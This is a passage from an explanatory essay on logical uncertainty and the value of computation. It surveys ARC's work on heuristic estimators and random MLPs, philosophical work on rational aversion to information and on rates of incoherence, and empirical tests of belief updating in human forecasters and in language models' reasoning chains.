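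They also found two difficulties with the properties themselves. First, a program could satisfy iterated estimation by checking whether the expression was one of its own later estimates and, if so, printing its present estimate. It would be like a buyer who insists that her credence will average 0.1 after the run but has no idea how the run will affect it. Second, both equations contain the code of G, so they do little to settle simple questions, such as whether a remote digit of pi should get 0.1.

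### Accuracy over a class of expressions

To avoid these difficulties, Christiano and colleagues tried replacing the estimator's opinion of its own errors with their actual average over a class of expressions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a quantity X if the average of

(Y − f(Y)) × X

is 0 over the class. When X is always 1, this means that f is right on average. When X is f itself, they call the property self-accuracy. In general, f is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X to f wouldn't reduce its average squared error.

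In a class of remote digits of pi where each digit is equally common, always answering 0.1 to "is it a 7?" is right on average. Let T be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't, and let X be 1 if the prime light comes on and 0 if it doesn't. The average of (T − 0.1) × X is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.06 rather than 0, so the constant answer isn't accurate with respect to the light. Answering 0.25 when the light is on and 0 when it is off corrects this. These are the same credences that made the light worth 20 cents.

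The natural way to combine estimates from several arguments is linear regression, which finds the weighted sum with the lowest average squared error. The result is always accurate with respect to each estimate in the sum, but this method requires calculating the weights. Christiano and colleagues looked at two problems where this goes wrong.

The first is to estimate the average product of several normally distributed quantities with mean 0, given the covariance of each pair. The exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs. There are three ways to do this with four quantities and about 655 million with twenty. An argument can cover many terms at once. For example, if we divide the twenty quantities into five groups of four and pair them only within groups, we can add up 3⁵, or 243, terms by multiplying five three-term sums.

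To combine two such partial sums, we need to know how many terms they share. If each covers 100 terms and they share m, the regression weight on each is 100/(100 + m), which falls from 1 when they share no terms to 1/2 when they share all 100. Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating the overlap can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. They conjecture that no other method of combining the sums is both efficient and accurate. We can estimate the overlap by random sampling, but their algorithm may take exponentially long when the sets of terms are nearly identical.

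Their other problem is the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, we choose one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply them. We do this for every possible choice and add up the products. For a table with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), the permanent is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4.

We can make three quick estimates. If we ignore the restrictions on rows and columns, each entry averages 1.5, and two products of 1.5 × 1.5 give 4.5. If we use the row averages, 2 and 1, two products of 2 × 1 give 4. If we use the column averages instead, we get 4.5 again. A sensible way to combine these estimates is to multiply 4.5 by a correction for rows, 4/4.5, and a correction for columns, 4.5/4.5. The result is 4, which is the exact answer in this case.

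Linear regression over random tables instead adds the row and column estimates and subtracts a multiple of the unrestricted one. For a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are 0, so the combined estimate is negative, although a table without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. The multiplicative method avoids negative estimates here but isn't accurate over any natural class of tables that they know of. They found no natural method that was both accurate and never negative for tables without negative entries.

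The choice of class is also arbitrary, as it was when the buyer had to decide which digits hers was typical of. Christiano and colleagues therefore rejected accuracy as a substitute for the two earlier properties, and had no other substitute to propose. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on this work reports that linearity and respect for proofs have held up best, but that some unreasonable estimators have both properties.

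### Results since 2025

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted a more definite goal, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The task is to estimate a program's average output at least as well as you could by running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. The estimate must not rely on unexamined cases resembling examined ones.

Suppose someone wants to know what proportion of a million remote digits of pi are 7s, computes a hundred of them, and finds that twenty are 7s. Someone who relies on sampling will estimate 20%. An estimator based on the presumption that the digits are unrelated will add a tenth of the remaining digits to those twenty, which gives 10.001%. If the digits are biased, that estimate stays wrong until someone supplies an argument that accounts for the bias. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) defends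 the view that such an argument always exists when a presumption like this fails.

ARC aims to predict how neural networks will behave, including how often one would do something disastrous that is too rare to show up in tests. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), its executive director estimated that ARC had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

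The main new result is also about neural networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study simple networks with random weights. Their algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running any input through it. It approximates the means, covariances and higher-order correlations for each layer from those of the layer before. The Alignment Research Center introduced the general method in 2022, but its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that new details were essential for achieving low errors.

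Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose layers apply polynomial functions. In experiments with a more common function and a width of 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, versions that tracked the most detailed correlations began to do worse than sampling. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples require, the algorithm also estimated the probabilities of events that occur about once in 570,000 times, with a typical error under 30%. A sample of that size would almost always miss such events.

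This is strong evidence that an estimator can beat sampling without generalising from examples, but the guarantee covers only average squared error over random networks. It tells us little about networks after training, and the algorithm has no separate arguments to combine. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) makes similar progress on permanents, with methods that compete with sampling on random tables. This is a different test from combining row and column arguments sensibly for any table.

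None of these results provides an estimator with all the properties that Christiano and colleagues wanted. *A Mike's-Eye View* also says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to turn a discovered structure into advice for an estimator in even one non-trivial case. So the buyer's 80 cents still depends on properties that no estimator has been shown to have together.

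## Reasoners that are incoherent or may update badly

People don't always reason as they should, so the buyer of the digit ticket also needs to know what a free run is worth to someone who might mishandle the result.

### When it is rational not to look

Good's proof assumes the buyer is sure that she will conditionalise. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that rational people shouldn't be sure of this. Whether someone will conditionalise tomorrow is an empirical question, and a stroke could prevent it. Psychologists have also found many errors in people's inferences. Arguments that people *should* conditionalise don't justify being sure that they will, because someone can plan to run ten kilometres and still doubt that they will finish.

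In Neth's main example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. Before deciding, she can see the first toss for free. If she conditionalises, seeing it makes no difference. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take a bet that, by her present credences, loses 50 cents on average. Looking therefore costs her ε/2 dollars in expectation, so she should decline to look.

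Looking can be harmful even when it is informative. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, so that after one head Ann should have credence 2/3 in another. She can now make a small bet on another head, to win or lose $1, or a large one, to win $2 or lose $10. With credence 2/3, the small bet is worth 33 cents to her and the large one loses $2 on average. If she overreacts to the first toss and takes the large bet, looking has hurt her. She should refuse to look if she thinks the chance of this is above 1/7, even if she would not in fact make the mistake. (Neth sets her mistaken credence at 0.9, where the two bets tie, so it has to be slightly higher for her to prefer the large one.)

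Now suppose the buyer's program prints its answer in binary, such as 0111 for a 7, and she has to convert it. She has a probability ε of getting this wrong. If she does, she is equally likely to end up with any of the nine other digits, and she is always certain of her answer. By her present credences, the run is worth

0.1 × (1 − ε) × $8 − 0.9 × (ε/9) × $2 = $0.80 − ε × $1.

The gain disappears when the chance of a misreading reaches 80%. The threshold is this high because most misreadings turn one losing digit into another. If the program instead showed a green light for a 7 and a red light otherwise, and she confused the two with probability ε, the run would be worth $0.80 − ε × $2.60, and the gain would disappear at ε = 4/13, or about 31%.

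The run can hurt her only because she becomes certain of what she reads. If she allowed for her mistakes, her credence after reading a 7 in binary would be 1 − ε, and she would turn the ticket down whenever ε was above 0.8. The martingale property doesn't reveal the problem here, because she has a 0.1 chance of ending up certain of a 7 whatever ε is. Reflection does fail, because her present credence in a 7, conditional on her becoming certain of a 7, is only 1 − ε.

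### Neth's general theorem

Neth defines the value of information as the present expected utility of whatever the person will actually choose after learning, minus that of the best choice now. This is the definition that Pettigrew prefers. If E stands for the possible findings and f for the available acts, it is

Σ_E P(E) Σ_f P(choose f | E) × EU(f | E) − max_f EU(f).

The formula assumes that, given the finding, the person's choice provides no further evidence about which act is best. This excludes people, such as clairvoyants, whose departures from conditionalisation track the truth. Under this assumption, Neth proves that doubts about how one will update can never raise the value of information. He also proves that, if payoffs can be of any size, anyone who gives a positive probability to not conditionalising would do better to refuse free information in some decision. This applies even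 to people who are sure they will be rational but unsure whether rationality requires conditionalising.

In the digit ticket example, even a small chance of misreading the output can make the run not worth accepting. If the ticket's price rises from $2 to $9.90, a buyer who reads binary perfectly gains only one cent from the run. If she has a chance ε of misreading it, the run is worth $0.01 − ε × $1, so she should refuse it when ε is above 1%.

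The theorem is consistent with the case of the inattentive buyer, whose silent program can't harm her in any decision. Neth assumes that people always become certain of the true finding and can go wrong only in what they conclude from it, whereas the inattentive buyer doesn't take in the silence at all.

Neth thinks this explains some ordinary refusals. A patient may decline a blood test because a small rise within the normal range would alarm them into further tests they now consider unnecessary. People could refuse for other reasons, such as fear of bad news, but a buyer who knows she tends to misread program output has a good reason, like the patient's, to decline it.

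### Measuring incoherence instead of excusing it

Ann's credences obey the probability axioms, and she worries only about her future ones. But the buyer's credence of 0.1 is already incoherent by the standard axioms. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, agree that the buyer is incoherent and ask how incoherent she is.

They use a betting game devised by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which a bookmaker posts a price for each of several quantities and a gambler may buy or sell any amount at those prices. For example, the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2, so if the bookmaker posts any price other than $2 for a ticket that pays this digit in dollars, the gambler can make a sure profit.

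Hacking, Garber and Gaifman avoid this result by changing what counts as possible or which statements have to fit together. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that Garber's and Gaifman's rules are still too strict, because the gaps in a real person's reasoning needn't match the gaps the rules allow. This seems right, since Gaifman's reasoner may not overlook any proof within her set of sentences. They also ask what distinction Hacking can still draw between coherent and incoherent prices, and object that none of these proposals includes a theory of decision. The last objection seems unfair to Hacking, who used expected utility to work out how many steps of a calculation his bettor should pay for.

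They also consider Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who withholds information on the statistician's instructions. Suppose a statistician knows that pi begins 3.14159 but doesn't know the next digit. A square drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, covers 2/π of the circle's area. The assistant picks random points in the circle and reports only whether each one fell in a certain region, without saying that the region is this square. The statistician starts by treating all values for the region's share of the circle as equally likely. After 10¹⁶ points, she is more than 99.9% sure that this share is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant, who knows about the square, can then tell her that the next digit of pi is almost certainly 2.

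The statistician's probabilities stay coherent only because she doesn't know which region it is. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that it is unclear how she could describe what she knows about pi precisely enough to set up the right substitute problem.

Their own proposal is to measure degrees of incoherence. Rounding probabilities to either ten or two decimal places can allow a sure loss, but rounding to two is clearly worse. They define the rate of incoherence as the sure loss a gambler can force on the reasoner, divided by a measure of the amount at risk, which they call an escrow. For mathematical questions, they use the size of the stake as the escrow. The rate for a single $1 ticket is then the gap between its price and what it will pay.

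This gives a measure of the buyer's progress. Suppose she prices a $1 ticket on each of the ten digits at 10 cents, and the escrow for several bets is the total of the stakes. A gambler who knows the answer does best by buying the winning ticket, which earns 90 cents per dollar staked, so her rate is 0.9. If the prime light comes on and she moves to 0.25 for each of the four prime digits, the rate falls to 0.75. If it stays off and she moves to 1/6 for each of the other six, the rate falls to about 0.83, and after the full run it is 0.

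### Learning from an incoherent starting point

Seidenfeld and colleagues show that Bayesian reasoning can still make sense for someone who is incoherent. Suppose a bettor's credences about a digit total only 0.8, with 0.1 in a 7, 0.2 in the other three primes together and 0.5 in the rest. She must price a ticket on a 7 that the seller will cancel and refund if the digit isn't prime. The usual formula for conditional probability gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 1/3. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that adding a price calculated this way doesn't increase the rate at which a gambler can make her lose.

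That theorem is about bets she accepts today. Seidenfeld and colleagues warn that how she should change her credences when she learns something is a separate question. The theorem also assumes that no single price guarantees a loss by itself, which is not true of prices for a digit of pi.

They also have a result about learning. Suppose someone starts with incoherent credences about a fixed quantity, gives every possible value some credence, and applies Bayes's rule to a long series of independent observations. If her probabilities for the observations, given each possible value, are coherent and differ from one value to another, her credences will almost surely concentrate on the true value, and her rate of incoherence will approach 0. The statistician can therefore pick random points in the circle herself, record whether each one falls in the square, and treat 2/π as unknown, without needing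 an assistant to keep the secret.

Sampling is a very slow way to compute pi. Each additional decimal place takes about a hundred times as many points, so sampling would never reach the quadrillionth. A buyer who assigns probability 1 to a program showing the right digit can learn that digit in a single update when she sees the output.

But the proposal gives her little guidance on what that run is worth. With total stakes as the escrow, a buyer whose rate is already 0.9 could price another $1 ticket on a 7 anywhere between 10 and 90 cents without raising the rate. To get the figure of 80 cents, she has to calculate with her credences as if they were coherent, because a rule against becoming more incoherent doesn't lead her to it.

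### A test for changes of mind

Neth's buyer needs to estimate how likely she is to update badly, which depends partly on how people actually change their minds. Augenblick and Rabin (2019, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*) devised a test of rational updating that requires only a record of someone's credences. The tester doesn't need to know what the person learned or should have concluded.

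For a credence p in some statement, they define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and is 0 at certainty. If the credence changes from p to q, the movement is (q − p)², and the reduction in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). A little algebra gives

movement − reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q).

By the martingale property, the expected value of q is p, so the right side is 0 on average. Summing over any number of steps shows that expected movement equals expected reduction in uncertainty.

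The buyer's uncertainty about whether the digit is 7 starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and ends at 0. The movement is 0.81 if the digit is 7 and 0.01 if it isn't, so the expected movement is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she sees the prime light before the full result, her credence moves in two steps, but the expected total movement is still 0.09.

A person's beliefs therefore move too much if they keep changing without becoming more certain, and may move too little if they become certain with hardly any change of direction. Augenblick and Rabin show that overreacting to evidence and neglecting prior probabilities lead to too much movement, while underreaction and sufficiently strong confirmation bias lead to too little.

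The test can't detect any error in a step that starts from a credence of 0.5, because 2p − 1 is then 0. It passes the drifting bettor, whose credence moves from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 regardless of the truth, because the movement and the reduction are both 0.16. It would flag the inattentive buyer, whose expected movement is 0.081 and expected reduction is 0.009, although her program can't harm her. So the test doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

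### What people's forecasts show

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable trait. A computer program's predictions of baseball games moved slightly too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair nearly passed the test after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

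*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. In another experiment, *Fooling Yourself* (2026) estimated how strongly participants reacted to informative signals, on a scale where a Bayesian scores 1. The average estimates ranged from about 1.7 to 3.3.

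If this pattern also holds for computation, the buyer should worry more about the prime light or a quick, unreliable program than about the full run. But these studies are about information from outside sources, and people may respond differently to the results of their own reasoning.

### Language models that only think

A language model can write a long chain of reasoning about a question without receiving new observations. If its stated confidence changes along the way, that confidence is what Good called a dynamic probability. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model's initial confidence predicts the change.

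The six models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They forecast real events, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. In some runs a single model reasoned step by step, and in others two copies debated. The models were told to think critically, told to stick to their first opinion, or given no special instructions. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the confidence it expressed from 0 to 1.

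He and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the changes:

change in confidence = M × initial confidence + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, the average change for statements that start at 0.9 is 0.08 higher than for statements that start at 0.1. A reasoner whose changes average 0 at every starting level has a score of 0, but a score of 0 doesn't guarantee this, because adding 0.1 to every credence would also give a score of 0.

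For single models reasoning step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. The three negative scores all came from paper decisions by models told to stick to their first opinion. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall, as the average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instructions. In debates about forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from 0.

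The starting belief usually predicted how further reasoning would move it, and the models tended to become more extreme in the direction they already favoured. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. The effect is small at each step but can build up over a long chain. He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, which has since become standard.

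### Newer models with new data

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models had to find the best combination of ingredients or conditions, such as a solvent and a temperature, by choosing batches of experiments and seeing the results. A judge model read more than 13,000 pieces of their reasoning and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option was to be in the best combination.

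Akke and colleagues found that noise in such readings biases both tests. If the judge rates a belief too high, its next reading will probably be lower even if the belief hasn't changed. This makes a rational reasoner look as if it overreacts. When they simulated an ideal Bayesian and added noise to its credences, its Martingale Score was −0.035 instead of 0, and its excess movement was 0.024. After their corrections, both were close to 0.

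With these corrections, all five models still overreacted to the data. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. The result was the same when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemical names with generic labels or inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose.

This doesn't contradict the earlier finding. Such noise lowers the Martingale Score, so it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, though a judge that rates a finished argument as more confident than an opening guess could. The tasks also differ, since most of the earlier ones involved reasoning without new data. The models may become more committed to their initial beliefs when they reason without new data and overreact when they receive results, but nobody has tested the same models both ways on the same questions.

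Two other recent papers look at reasoning without outside data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property for a model that keeps answering while reading its own previous answers. These answers contain no outside data, so the model's probabilities shouldn't shift systematically as it reads them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) asks whether models that become less confident at a mistaken step then recover their confidence too easily. Across 117 confidence drops of at least ten percentage points in four models, confidence recovered no more after mistakes than after correct steps. It tended to recover in both cases, which would make the next change predictable. But noisy measurements would produce the same pattern, because some of the drops would just be measurements that happened to be low.

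### Predictable changes and accuracy

A reasoner can violate the martingale property while becoming more accurate, or satisfy it while becoming less accurate. The table gives expected Brier scores for two examples, the inattentive buyer and the drifting bettor. Lower scores are better.

| | Credence before | Expected credence after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive buyer | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
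| Drifting bettor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

A further complication is that the tests use actual averages over many questions, not the reasoner's own expectations. Suppose a cautious mathematician gives credence 0.6 to conjectures that look true and 0.4 to those that look false, although her hunches are right 90% of the time. She then works out every answer correctly. Beforehand, she expects no change in her credence on average. But the conjectures that start at 0.6 end up at 0.9 on average, and those that start at 0.4 end up at 0.1, so her Martingale Score is 3. He and colleagues would count this as extreme entrenchment, but her only fault was that her initial credences were too cautious, and her Brier score falls from 0.18 to 0.

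Akke and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that satisfying the martingale property is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing experiments well. In forecasting, however, He and colleagues found that setups with Martingale Scores further from 0 tended to have worse Brier scores. Forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50% when the Martingale Score was near 0, and worse when it was about 0.04. The team could not establish such a link for paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. The forecasting result compares different setups, so it doesn't show whether the models' final answers were less accurate than their first ones.
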